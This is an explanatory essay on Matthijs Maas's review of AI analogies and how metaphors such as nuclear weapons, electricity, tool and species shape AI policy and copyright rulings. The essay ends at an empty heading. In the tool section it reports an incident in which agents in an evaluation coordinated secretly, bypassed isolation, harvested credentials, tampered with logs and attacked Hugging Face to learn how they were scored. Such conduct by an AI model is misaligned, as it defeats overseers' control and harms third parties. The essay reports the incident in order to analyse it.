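# AI Metaphors and Policy: Matthijs Maas's "AI Is Like…" Review

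## The 2023 review: its argument and its list of 55 analogies

Officials, engineers and journalists have often likened artificial intelligence (AI) to other things, including a tool, a brain, a nuclear weapon and electricity. The comparison they choose can affect policy. People will look for ways to stop AI spreading if they think of it as a weapon, but will want everyone to have access if they think of it as electricity. Scholars of technology law had studied such effects for years, mostly in relation to the internet. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gathered their findings and applied them to AI in LawAI's 2023 literature review, *AI is Like…*.

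The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organization formerly called the Legal Priorities Project, published Maas's review as the second of four between September and November 2023. The others cover international AI institutions, key terms, and the field of AI governance as a whole. LawAI's staff page, *Dr Matthijs M. Maas*, lists him as a senior research fellow with a doctorate in law from the University of Copenhagen and earlier jobs in security think tanks and diplomacy.

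The review has no methods section. Maas draws on law, political science and the history of technology, picks cases that illustrate a point, and describes the resulting list of analogies as non-exhaustive. The list is therefore good evidence that people have made a given comparison, but no evidence of how often they make it or who makes it. By contrast, Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, selected 43 works by searching several databases by keyword and screening the results against written criteria.

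Maas uses "analogy" to mean a way of talking about an AI issue that borrows from another phenomenon, technology or historical event. The speaker assumes that the two are alike in some respect (technical, political, moral) and that the likeness bears on how to judge the issue or respond to it. Maas uses "metaphor" and "analogy" more or less interchangeably because people seem to process both in similar ways. A frame presents an issue in a way that makes some features and remedies prominent and others easy to miss, and analogies are one common source of frames. Maas reserves "foundational metaphor" for a comparison so embedded in policy that people may no longer notice it is one. Branch's *What's in a Name?* (2021) had already proposed a category of that name for metaphors that a label implies without anyone stating them.

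### From the laboratory to the courtroom

Maas identifies five stages in a technology's life at which metaphors influence it, starting with invention. His main example is the electric car, which enthusiasts began calling a "computer on wheels" after General Motors cancelled its EV1 in the early 2000s. Maas cites the argument that this phrase kept engineers and investors interested through the slump. Matthew Eisler tells the story in *Computers on Wheels?* (2023), published in Issues in Science and Technology. Martin Eberhard and Marc Tarpenning, the engineers who founded Tesla, professed to know little about cars or batteries. They reasoned that they could assemble a car from parts bought from suppliers, as computer makers did, and run it on laptop cells. Eberhard won over a Sanyo factory manager by pointing out that one car would need as many cells as 2,000 notebook computers.

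Eisler agrees that the metaphor kept the project going, but only until federal support, beginning with the 2005 and 2007 energy laws, secured its future. Eisler also thinks the metaphor may have hidden engineering problems. Manufacturers designed laptop cells to last a few years, but an electric motor can run much longer.

Maas uses the Soviet Union as an example of how metaphors can also hold a field back. In the early 1950s, anti-American campaigns called cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the analogy between man and machine. Soviet scientists came to regard computers as tools to think with, and the Academy of Sciences did not recognize the label "AI" until 1987. Meanwhile, the United States spent $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on a program to build "machines that think".

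Kirtchik, in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* (2023), gives a more cautious account of the same history. Both Party philosophers and enthusiasts for cybernetics rejected the analogy. Many held that thinking is a social product that no calculating device could have. In 1961 Anatoly Dneprov, an engineer who wrote science fiction, imagined 1,400 young mathematicians in a stadium passing zeros and ones to one another for hours and, without knowing it, translating a Portuguese phrase into Russian. Dneprov's moral was that imitating thought is not thinking. Kirtchik traces the Soviet focus on managing large systems partly to the failings of the planned economy, and concludes that metaphors alone cannot explain what happened. This weakens the example, because if scientists had philosophical and practical reasons for their view of computers, "tools to think with" may have summarized those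 reasons more than it influenced anything.

In the second stage, academic study, a comparison can determine which disciplines study a technology and what methods they use. Maas gives the example of comparing software code to legal text, which encouraged lawyers to examine code's meaning and social effects when they might otherwise have studied only its techniques.

Metaphors can also shape the political agenda. Campaigners against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines emphasized the injuries these weapons inflict, which helped them win bans. Maas reports that the same approach did less for the campaign against "killer robots". Vivid framing is therefore not always enough, though the campaigns also differed in many other ways. Vague terms can help too, because groups that disagree about a great deal can all support "ethical AI".

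Once an issue is on the agenda, the comparison affects which problems and remedies policymakers consider. Early debates about nanotechnology used analogies with asbestos and with genetically modified organisms, which have very different histories of harm and public resistance. Proposals for new international bodies also imply comparisons. Calling for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency tacitly compares AI with nuclear technology, while using the physics laboratory CERN as the model presents AI as a shared research effort.

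The last stage is legislation and the courts. Judges, especially in common-law countries, already reason by analogy, and it is usually easier to extend an old law than to negotiate a new one. Opposing sides then fight what Maas calls a "battle of analogies". For example, plaintiffs called AI image generators collage tools, while others compared them to an art inspector taking measurements.

### Cyberspace and data

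Maas's fuller cases come from the internet. For more than a decade the US military spoke of "cyberspace" as a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and outer space. If the internet is a place where wars happen, it is natural to give the armed forces a large part in defending it and to set up a command for it. According to the LawAI review, the framing expanded the military's role in cybersecurity, supported the creation of US Cyber Command, and affected how lawyers applied international law to cyber operations. This is probably Maas's best case, because the outcome included an actual institution. But interests inside the Defense Department used the cyberspace language to argue for the new command, and they may have chosen the metaphor because they already wanted the policy. If so, it helped them persuade others but didn't shape their own views.

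Maas's second case concerns data, for which people have proposed at least four comparisons:

- **Oil.** Data is a commodity that belongs to whoever extracts it, and states compete for it. The comparison leaves out the history of the data before anyone collected it, so questions of misappropriation drop out of view.
- **Sunlight.** Data is everywhere and governments should see that it is pooled and shared for the public good. Individual claims to privacy count for less.
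- **Public utility.** Data is infrastructure. It needs public investment and new institutions, such as trusts that look after it on people's behalf.
- **Labor.** People produce data, so they should own it and be able to resist companies that profit from it without their say.

The four comparisons lead to quite different laws, so a parliament that began with oil would likely pass different ones from a parliament that began with labor. Maas sets out these implications, but this example, unlike the cyberspace one, does not include a particular statute or agency that exists because one comparison beat the others.

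In a third example, US courts in the mid-2000s tended to treat search engines like newspaper editorials when hearing disputes about censorship on search engines.

### Five themes, 56 rows

Maas sorts the analogies for AI itself into five themes: what AI is (essence), how it works (operation), how people relate to it (relation), what they use it for (function), and its side effects (impact). The table gives the number of rows under each theme and some contrasting entries.

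| Theme | Rows | Contrasting entries, with what each brings to policymakers' attention |
|---|---|---|
| Essence | 13 | Supernatural entity: a force beyond human control. Trick: exaggerated promises, and hype as a distraction from social problems. |
| Operation | 9 | Agent: goals, incentives and harmful interactions between systems. Pattern-matcher: bias, mimicry and fundamental limits. |
| Relation | 10 | Tool: reliability and engineering. Moral patient: the possible welfare claims of AI systems. Slave: full human ownership and control. |
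| Function | 15 | Labor enhancer: added strength for existing workers. Labor substitute: retraining and compensation for displaced ones. |
| Impact | 9 | Environmental pollutant: energy use and supply chains. Societal pollutant: the decay of online information. Driver of catastrophic risk: whether to pause development. |

Maas gives the total as 55, but the rows add up to 56, a difference that doesn't affect the argument. Many rows contain several comparisons, so the number of individual comparisons is higher than either figure. The "pattern-matcher" row, for example, includes both "autocomplete on steroids" and "stochastic parrot", a phrase for a system that strings words together by probability without understanding them.

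More seriously, many entries are not comparisons. "Software" and "autonomous system" are literal descriptions, and "generator of legal uncertainty" is a prediction about AI's effects. Maas's own definition requires a reference to a different phenomenon, which these entries lack. The list makes more sense as a list of frames, some of them metaphorical.

The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, a summary for lawyers, identifies "black box" and "organism" as contradictory metaphors, because nobody can see into a black box but biologists can study how an organism develops and functions. Calling AI a black box draws attention to its opacity and the resulting lack of accountability, but Maas points out that it may also make AI seem unalterable, and so divert attention from the human decisions and value judgments behind it. "Mirror to humanity" presents a biased system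 as a reflection of a biased society, which may excuse the technology itself.

### Whether a metaphor can be wrong

Maas does not oppose analogies and doubts that anyone could do without them. The review does not rank them. Different comparisons suit different purposes, and Maas writes that in some sense a metaphor cannot be "wrong", only more tenuous or less suitable. But near its end, the LawAI review lists the risk that analogies mislead by "alleging certain characteristics that do not actually exist", which would make them wrong in the ordinary sense of the word.

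The two statements are easier to reconcile if one separates a comparison from the inferences people draw from it. An electric car resembles a computer in some ways and differs in others, so calling the comparison true or false is not very useful. But the inference that cells made for laptops will work in cars is a factual claim, and it turned out to be wrong, since engineers had to modify the cells' chemistry. The comparison was still useful. Hatz argues similarly that a nuclear analogy can be valuable even where the two domains differ, because it is worth knowing that a successful nuclear policy would probably not work for AI.

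The same distinction helps in assessing another of Maas's warnings, that an analogy may miss a key trait of the technology. Every comparison leaves things out, and whether an omission matters depends on the comparison's purpose, but attributing a trait the technology doesn't have is always a mistake.

Some of the tension remains, because an analogy, by Maas's definition, already includes an assumed likeness that bears on how to respond. Part of the inference is therefore built into the comparison. Some labels can hardly be separated from a factual claim. Calling AI a trick means saying that its promise is exaggerated, which may be false, or may become false as the systems improve. Foundational metaphors are even harder to assess, because nobody states the inference. An officer who spoke of the cyberspace domain did not first have to argue that the internet is a place that armies can defend.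 Somebody has to state the inference before anyone can check it, and this seems the strongest reason for the five questions Maas proposes for evaluating a metaphor, which include asking what features it leaves out.

### Later use of the review

Later writers have mostly treated the review as a catalogue. Hatz cites it for the range of things people compare AI to, from the invention of fire to first contact with aliens. Brigitte Nerlich, who collects AI metaphors, presents it as a general framework in Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* (2025) and repeats the figure of 55. In *God, Servant, Master or Friend?*, Pease, Ackerman and Murray-Rust (2026) also repeat that figure, then propose three scales for popular metaphors, based on how much knowledge, power and goodness their users attribute to AI.

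The Regulatory Review engages more with the argument, and puts it more strongly than Maas does. According to its summary, figures of speech "could determine the shape that AI policy takes". Maas says their influence is not absolute, and cites an experiment in which a different metaphor for crime changed the size of a majority but did not overturn it. None of these four works tests whether changing a metaphor changes a policy.

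## Nuclear weapons, electricity, tool and species as comparisons for AI

Three familiar comparisons for AI have their own rows in Maas's list: "critical strategic asset (nuclear weapons)", "generally enabling technology (the new electricity)" and "tool". People also compare AI to a new species, but the list has no row for that. The closest rows are "animal", "alien" and "next evolutionary stage or successor".

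### Nuclear weapons

The case for the nuclear comparison rests mainly on how much is at stake. Hatz reports that scholars who use it point out that both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, affect the balance of power between states and could do harm on a global scale. The nuclear row in the LawAI list directs policymakers toward geopolitics, races between states and proliferation, but does not mention accidents or ordinary civilian use.

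US officials have mostly used the nuclear comparison to argue for speed. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race toward and acquire advanced AI. In February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2". Both examples appear in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an essay by Gibbons (2026) on the national security site War on the Rocks. Wright's department also posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", a line quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. The reasoning is that if AI is like the bomb, the first state to build it gains power over all the others, so the government should gather the money and scientists needed to get there first.

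Others use the same comparison to argue for controls. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company Google DeepMind, and Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, have both pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as an example for AI. The IAEA promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that states don't divert material to weapons. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an equivalent for AI, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Altman has also suggested a version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants. This suggestion compares AI with a reactor rather than a bomb, and leads to domestic safety rules. One proposal in Hatz's review would require developers to show that certain risks stay below a set threshold.

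People have used the Manhattan Project alone to support at least three policies. The commission took it as a reason to race. *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (The National Interest, 2025) draws on it to recommend developing talent and funding research steadily, which it claims China is doing better. An opinion piece in Common Dreams uses it to argue against racing at all, on the grounds that fear of a German bomb justified the project, although that threat had largely subsided by the time the work gathered pace. So you can't tell much about what somebody wants from the fact that they compare AI to nuclear weapons, unless you also know which episode they have in mind and whether they think it went well.

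The best defense of the comparison is probably Hatz's, because it does not depend on the two technologies being much alike. Hatz finds three other uses for nuclear history in the 43 works:

- It supplies concepts. One group of researchers combined the dilemma of a nuclear arms race with features of a race for patents, and found that investing in safety can increase risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Another adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states refrain from a bid for dominance because rivals could attack their AI infrastructure.
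- It supplies warnings. Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, so the philosopher Toby Ord rejects plans that put off AI safety work until just before powerful AI arrives. Ideas would leak, and rivals would be too close behind to leave much time.
- It makes radical proposals easier to discuss. Between 1944 and 1951 serious people proposed handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body. The best-known version, the Baruch Plan, failed, but it is a precedent for thinking on that scale.

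This works for scholars, who set out the differences before they draw a lesson. It works much less well for "Manhattan Project 2", where the listener is supposed to apply the earlier policy to AI unchanged. Hatz responds that researchers should keep examining nuclear history because policymakers already invoke it, which is a good reason to study the comparison but not to adopt it.

Gibbons criticizes the nuclear comparison, but not because she thinks AI is safe. She cites Maas's review for the number of competing comparisons and thinks the nuclear one has "won out" over them. She may be right about political talk, and Hatz also finds nuclear models dominant in proposals about catastrophic risk and international security. But the comparison has had less influence on the rules that governments have adopted than on speeches and proposals. The European Union's AI Act and the AI principles of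 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, draw on product safety law and ideas of responsible innovation.

Gibbons thinks command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing are neglected aspects of the comparison. She thinks the comparison is useful on command and control insofar as it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone. Members of Congress have proposed limiting that power for first use, most Americans tell pollsters they are uncomfortable with it, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide. The heads of AI companies, such as Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, also individually make decisions that could eventually harm millions.

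The nuclear comparison is wrong about how AI causes harm. A launch order can kill vast numbers of people in half an hour, whereas a released model does harm later, when other people misuse it at scale. Gibbons quotes two experts who argue in Foreign Affairs that the nuclear world has nothing comparable to releasing a powerful capability for the public to use and improve. She concludes that the US government needs time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is nearly the opposite of what the commission wanted.

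Congress can try to narrow a president's authority to launch nuclear weapons because it is a public power. But a chief executive who releases a model is mostly using a company's ordinary freedom to sell a product, so lawmakers would have to create a limit from scratch.

### Electricity

The LawAI list puts electricity in the same row as fire and the internal combustion engine. AI resembles them in how widely it can be used. If AI will spread through every industry, policymakers should consider access, increasing returns to scale, and who gains as the value of capital changes relative to labor. The comparison gives much less reason to race for AI or tightly restrict access to it, since electricity isn't something one party can win.

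The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the fullest version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They use the phrase to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. A reader could accept the description while doubting the prediction.

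Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. They separate the invention of new methods, the development of products that use them, and the decision by people and firms to adopt those products. Each happens at its own pace, and the economic effects arrive only after adoption. Rapid gains in what models can do therefore don't refute the prediction, but fast adoption in highly consequential tasks, which they analyze separately from other tasks, would count against it.

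They recommend policies that reduce uncertainty and build resilience, so that society can absorb shocks it did not foresee. They warn that drastic measures, taken because superintelligent AI would be hard to control, will make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. Its harms would then resemble those of earlier technologies under capitalism, such as inequality. But if AI turns out not to be normal, a government that prepared only for normal technology may have done too little. How much weight to give each mistake depends on how likely and how bad one thinks it is, which the comparison with electricity can't settle.

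Chakravorti (2026), writing in Foreign Policy, rejects the comparison with electrification and compares AI to nuclear weapons instead. The reasons include systemic risk, the need for coordination, and early years marked by brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions. Some of these fit the nuclear age better than others. Market speculation, for example, seems at least as typical of railways or the internet. One could also reasonably think that AI spreads like electricity but still needs coordination between states.

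### Tool

Calling AI a tool denies that it is a subject people could have any special relation to. The questions that remain from the LawAI list are about engineering, and they lead to policies on testing, maintenance, and rules for the people who make and use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool "that we can and should remain in control of". This combines a factual claim, that we can remain in control, with a moral claim that we should. Evidence that people had lost control of some system would count only against the factual claim. Their view is about society as a whole, and they leave open whether an individual user does better to think of a particular system as a tool, an intern or a tutor.

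The word became harder to apply in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A report by the independent evaluator METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

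These facts count against comparing AI to a tool. A tool stays where its owner puts it. Engineers can test drills one at a time, but testing agents that way would not reveal what hundreds of them do once they find a way to exchange messages. Electricity is a poor comparison for the same reason. It can kill, and it can fail across a whole region, but it doesn't look for ways around the safeguards that contain it. On this view, "agent" is the better comparison in Maas's list. It suggests policies such as monitoring what agents do, limiting what they can reach, and checking for coordination among them.

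Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues against that conclusion. Sinha criticizes coverage of the incident for phrases such as "rogue agency" and "clandestine coordination", and argues that describing AI in human terms distorts understanding and derails law. The main example is "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's invented facts, which suggests a mind that normally perceives the truth and has briefly lost touch with it. According to Sinha, a language model does the same thing, predicting plausible text, whether the result is true or false.

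That is a good objection to "hallucination" but a weaker one to "agent", because how a system produces its output doesn't settle what it then does. In Sinha's own account of the incident, agents bypassed barriers, "harvested" leaked credentials and "tampered" with logs. Those are also verbs of action, and it is hard to see how anyone could describe the incident accurately without them.

Sinha may have a stronger point about responsibility. Saying that the agents "went rogue" can make the company that built and ran them look like a bystander. But even if a court held OpenAI fully responsible, engineers would still need to know that the system can seek out credentials and use them. People can treat the system as a tool when assigning blame and still treat it as an agent when deciding how to contain it.

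### Species

Narayanan and Kapoor object to both utopian and dystopian visions for treating AI as "akin to a separate species", by which they mean a highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent entity. The three nearest rows in the LawAI list suggest quite different policies:

- **Animal.** An animal acts on its own to some extent but lacks full human competence. The questions are who is liable when it does damage, and whether it deserves protection from cruelty, either for its own sake or because cruelty coarsens the people who practice it.
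- **Alien.** An alien is inhuman, hard to understand and possibly deceptive. The likeness is a reason not to trust friendly conversation as evidence of what a system will do.
- **Next evolutionary stage or successor.** Here the subject is humanity's place in a very long history, and what people and their successors might owe each other. It is hard to derive a regulation from this, though someone who welcomed a successor might be less inclined to slow its arrival.

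The word "species" tends to suggest several things at once, namely that AI acts on its own, has its own interests, is foreign to us and may compete with us. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the rest. The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that agents can act in ways nobody authorized, but it provides little evidence about whether they have lasting interests, since by METR's account they were responding to the evaluation they were in. It is worrying that an agent would break rules to find out how it will be graded, but it could do so without being a rival life form.

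For this reason, the choice between "tool" and "species" is a poor one. Narayanan and Kapoor have strong arguments against the "species" comparison, but those arguments do not show that "tool" is the right one.

### "Super intelligence"

President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026 that official US documents would call AI "super intelligence" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). A week later he signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In the speech, he also rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Slashdot, 2026, *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI*). He vowed to encourage the technology rather than rein it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*).

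The new name is a frame but hardly an analogy, since it does not refer to any other technology or event. Its history also makes it awkward for this purpose. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders argued for an international agency in *Governance of superintelligence*. Trump used almost the same word to argue against international control, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

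In Sinha's transcription, the speech made the intended inference explicit: "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". But Wright had been talking about a second Manhattan Project 19 months earlier. The administration wanted to win the race long before it changed the name, so that policy can't have come from the name.

### Maas's five questions applied to the nuclear comparison

Maas proposes the five groups of questions in the LawAI review as a starting point for judging any metaphor, but does not work through an example. The nuclear comparison is a good one to try because it is very common and the people who use it disagree so much.

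1. *Which features does the comparison focus on, and do they matter in the way it presents them?* It focuses on catastrophic harm, on the advantage that goes to the leading state, and on dangerous capabilities reaching more hands. All of these would matter a great deal if AI has them. The particular versions add further assumptions. "Manhattan Project" implies a finish line, like the first successful bomb test in July 1945. "An IAEA for AI" implies that there is some material for inspectors to count.

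2. *What other comparisons could describe the same features?* For rivalry between states there is the Space Race, which one scholar in Hatz's review uses to study prestige as a motive for the United States and China. For catastrophic harm, CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* proposes nuclear winter, the long cooling that might follow a nuclear war, in place of the war itself. The worry is that comparing AI with a sudden attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. For the spread of capabilities there is computer security, where publishing a software flaw has traditionally helped defenders to fix it. Maas warns that this comparison may mislead as well, because society can't patch its own weaknesses so easily.

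3. *Does it capture those features well?* Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz find serious faults in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). A state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even an old, crude one changes its position in the world. AI's value rises by degrees with performance. They allow that superintelligence might alter this by giving its creator a lasting lead, so the finish line depends on a forecast. The IAEA's material is a problem too. Bombs need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce. The closest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, and a few companies do dominate their design and manufacture, but smugglers have reportedly taken many to China and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Chips are also harder to detect than radioactive material. Against this, one study in Hatz's review argues that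 verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones, if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments prepare the methods in advance. The comparison therefore does better on hardware than on software.

4. *What does it hide?* Private companies lead AI development, while governments built the first bombs. A treaty that bound only states, and left the companies to them, could miss the people making the decisions that concern Gibbons. The comparison also hides copying. Once a developer has released a trained model, anyone can duplicate it, and no control on chips will bring it back. Ordinary uses disappear as well. Kahn and Horowitz point out that existing bodies already govern bank loans, consumer products and most other areas where people apply AI, and a government preoccupied with proliferation may neglect to update them.

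5. *Which policies, coalitions and institutions does it favor?* It favors crash programs, deterrence, export controls and inspection. It makes the Energy Department, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, look like a natural home for AI. It can bring together people who fear extinction and people who fear China, since both think the stakes are enormous, but they part as soon as someone proposes to slow down. Rivals may be harder still to recruit. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and a plan that locked in an American lead in AI would invite the same answer. Kahn and Horowitz would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, take a different lesson from nuclear history,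 that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than any international framework and should come first.

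## Analogies in court and definitions in statutes

Politicians can compare AI to a bomb without saying exactly which rule follows. Judges have to be more precise because their rulings decide who wins. They often have no statute written for a new technology, and they have to follow precedent by treating like cases alike, so they must decide which older case the new one resembles.

The LawAI review adds some less principled reasons why judges rely on analogy. People tend to see new disputes through categories they already know, and feel more comfortable with existing law. Analogy also lets judges settle a case without reopening arguments about the law's purpose.

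A comparison can determine which set of rules applies to a technology. This is why social media firms have resisted the name "media company" and prefer "technology company". International lawyers have likened autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in combat, and the laws of war treat each of these differently.

### Copyright and the contents of a model

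Maas describes a battle of analogies over whether image generators are like collage tools or art inspectors. It comes from lawsuits against the makers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and others. The plaintiffs called the generator a "collage tool" and claimed that it stores compressed copies of its training images. If that is right, the developer copied the pictures by storing them, and both the model and its output may infringe copyright. An art inspector only takes measurements, which nobody owns, so under that analogy training would either fall outside copyright or count as fair use, the American defense for some kinds of unlicensed copying.

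Each comparison includes a factual claim about what is inside the model, which experts can investigate. The inspector comparison also leaves out a step, because an inspector can measure a painting on a gallery wall, but a developer must obtain a digital copy before training can begin. In August 2024 William Orrick, a federal judge in California, let the main copyright claims against Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, go forward without deciding which comparison was right.

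Two European courts then ruled on the factual claim a week apart and reached opposite results. On November 4, 2025, the High Court in London decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, which licenses photographs, had dropped its claim about training for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain. The main remaining copyright question was whether Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Justice Joanna Smith held that it was not, because the model does not store Getty's photographs and never has. In December she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

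In the German case, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the music rights group GEMA sued over song lyrics by nine well-known German writers, which it said ChatGPT could repeat almost word for word. OpenAI answered that its models learn general patterns and do not store specific training data, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. The Munich Regional Court disagreed. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court found that memorizing the lyrics in the model and delivering them to a user were both acts of reproduction. A copyright exception for text and data mining covered the copying needed to assemble the training data, but not the training.

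OpenAI appealed, and the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the appeal as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Preiss and Hersey (2025) expected the appeal to turn on whether models memorize their training data. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that the memorization was incidental, so the court mistook training for copying. That objection seems stronger for works that a model retains only in fragments. If a prompt can reproduce nearly all of a lyric, the model contains the text, even if it got there incidentally.

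The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different kinds of model, different statutes and different evidence. A language model may retain a famous song that appears on thousands of websites but nothing quotable from an obscure novel. A model can therefore contain copies of some works and not others, and neither the "collage tool" nor the "art inspector" metaphor reflects this. Both courts could decide without an analogy because the result depended on evidence about storage and on the meaning of "reproduction" or "infringing copy".

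### Training schoolchildren to write

American judges have relied on comparisons more openly, partly because fair use is a flexible doctrine. The Copyright Act requires them to consider four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market.

Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on fair use in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors whose books Anthropic had copied to train its Claude models. In his *Order on Fair Use* (June 23, 2025), Alsup assumed that the models had memorized books by compressing copies of them, which is the factual half of the "collage tool" argument. He still found the training highly transformative, meaning that it put the books to a very different purpose. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users any infringing text, and Anthropic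 used software to prevent this.

The authors were the first to compare the models to people. They argued that training a model was like training a person to read and write, and that they should be able to forbid it. Alsup used the comparison against them, reasoning that readers may have to pay for a book, but not each time they remember it or draw on it in their own writing. He likened the models to "any reader aspiring to be a writer". When the authors predicted an explosion of competing works, Alsup assumed they were right but replied that they might as well complain about training schoolchildren to write well, because copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

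Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, called the comparison "inapt" in *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors had sued over Meta's Llama models. He wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that a child who learns to write is nothing like a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with very little time or creativity. Chhabria called the resulting harm "market dilution". For example, Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson would probably keep its readers, but lesser-known biographies of Johnson might not, and fewer people would then write them.

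Chhabria expected that training on protected books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Yet Meta won. The authors had hardly mentioned dilution and offered no evidence of how Llama's output would affect sales of their own books. Their other two arguments failed as well:

- They said Llama could reproduce their text. But neither side's expert could get more than 50 words out of it from any of the books, even with prompts designed for the purpose.
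- They said they had lost the chance to license their books for training. Chhabria held that they had no right to that market. Every unlicensed use deprives somebody of a possible license fee, so counting that loss would decide every fair use case for the copyright holder.

Both companies won on training, although one judge had embraced the schoolchildren comparison and the other had rejected it, so the comparison was not necessary for the result. How much it contributed to Alsup's reasoning varies by factor. On the purpose of the use, it mostly illustrated a conclusion that Alsup could also support with the statute, which excludes methods, concepts and principles from protection, and with an earlier ruling in favor of Google Books. *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, from the Copyright Alliance, a group representing copyright holders, seems a little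 unfair when it complains that the order gives little explanation beyond the new text that models generate and the comparison to an aspiring writer.

The comparison mattered more on market harm. Alsup's other main authority was *Sega*, an appeals ruling that allowed a company to copy a console maker's code to make compatible games. Chhabria distinguished it, reasoning that the competing products in such cases had gained nothing from the creative expression in the copied material, whereas language models write better because they have trained on good writing. Anyone relying on *Sega* needs an answer to this, and the comparison with schoolchildren is one, since children also learn from other people's expression and we don't object.

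But a likeness in how the learning happens doesn't settle the fourth factor, which concerns the later effect on the market. Chhabria has the stronger argument here, because a class of thirty children will not produce a million novels. Copyright law might still be right to tolerate a huge number of new books that copy nobody's text, but one would have to defend that directly, as a view about what copyright is for.

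The disagreement matters most to the next group of authors who sue. Evidence that AI-written books have flooded their market could win them the case under Chhabria's view, but it would be irrelevant under Alsup's.

### The American cases since 2025

No appeals court will review Alsup's comparison in *Bartz*, because the parties settled. Alsup had held that Anthropic's downloading of millions of pirated books for a permanent library was not fair use, regardless of what the company later did with them. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 works before fees, and a judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). Authors can still sue over infringing output or future conduct. The art inspector and schoolchild analogies had no bearing on the costliest issue in the case, which was where the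 books had come from.

In March 2026 Chhabria let the authors in *Kadrey* add a claim that Meta had helped others to infringe by sharing parts of books while downloading them through the file-sharing system BitTorrent. In June they asked to appeal the fair use ruling immediately, according to MLex's *Authors seek to appeal US ruling* (2026). Chhabria made them wait until the issue could go to the appeals court with other cases in a "tidy package", according to Law360's docket page, *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

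The first American appeals ruling on AI training and fair use concerned a legal search tool that Ross Intelligence had built to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Ross's contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, taking many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, the short statements of legal points that editors attach to court opinions. Ross presented the dispute as one about the future of legal AI, but on September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case."

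"Ordinary copyright case" is also a frame. It shifts attention from the novelty of the technology to what the newcomer did to its rival. But the facts would have been bad for Ross under any description, since it had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw. The ruling may not apply to chatbots, because Ross's tool only returned passages from existing opinions, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court was careful to say this was not a generative AI case. As of November 5, 2026, American courts had not settled whether companies may train on copyrighted work, according to Williams (2026) in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

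### Liability for what chatbots write

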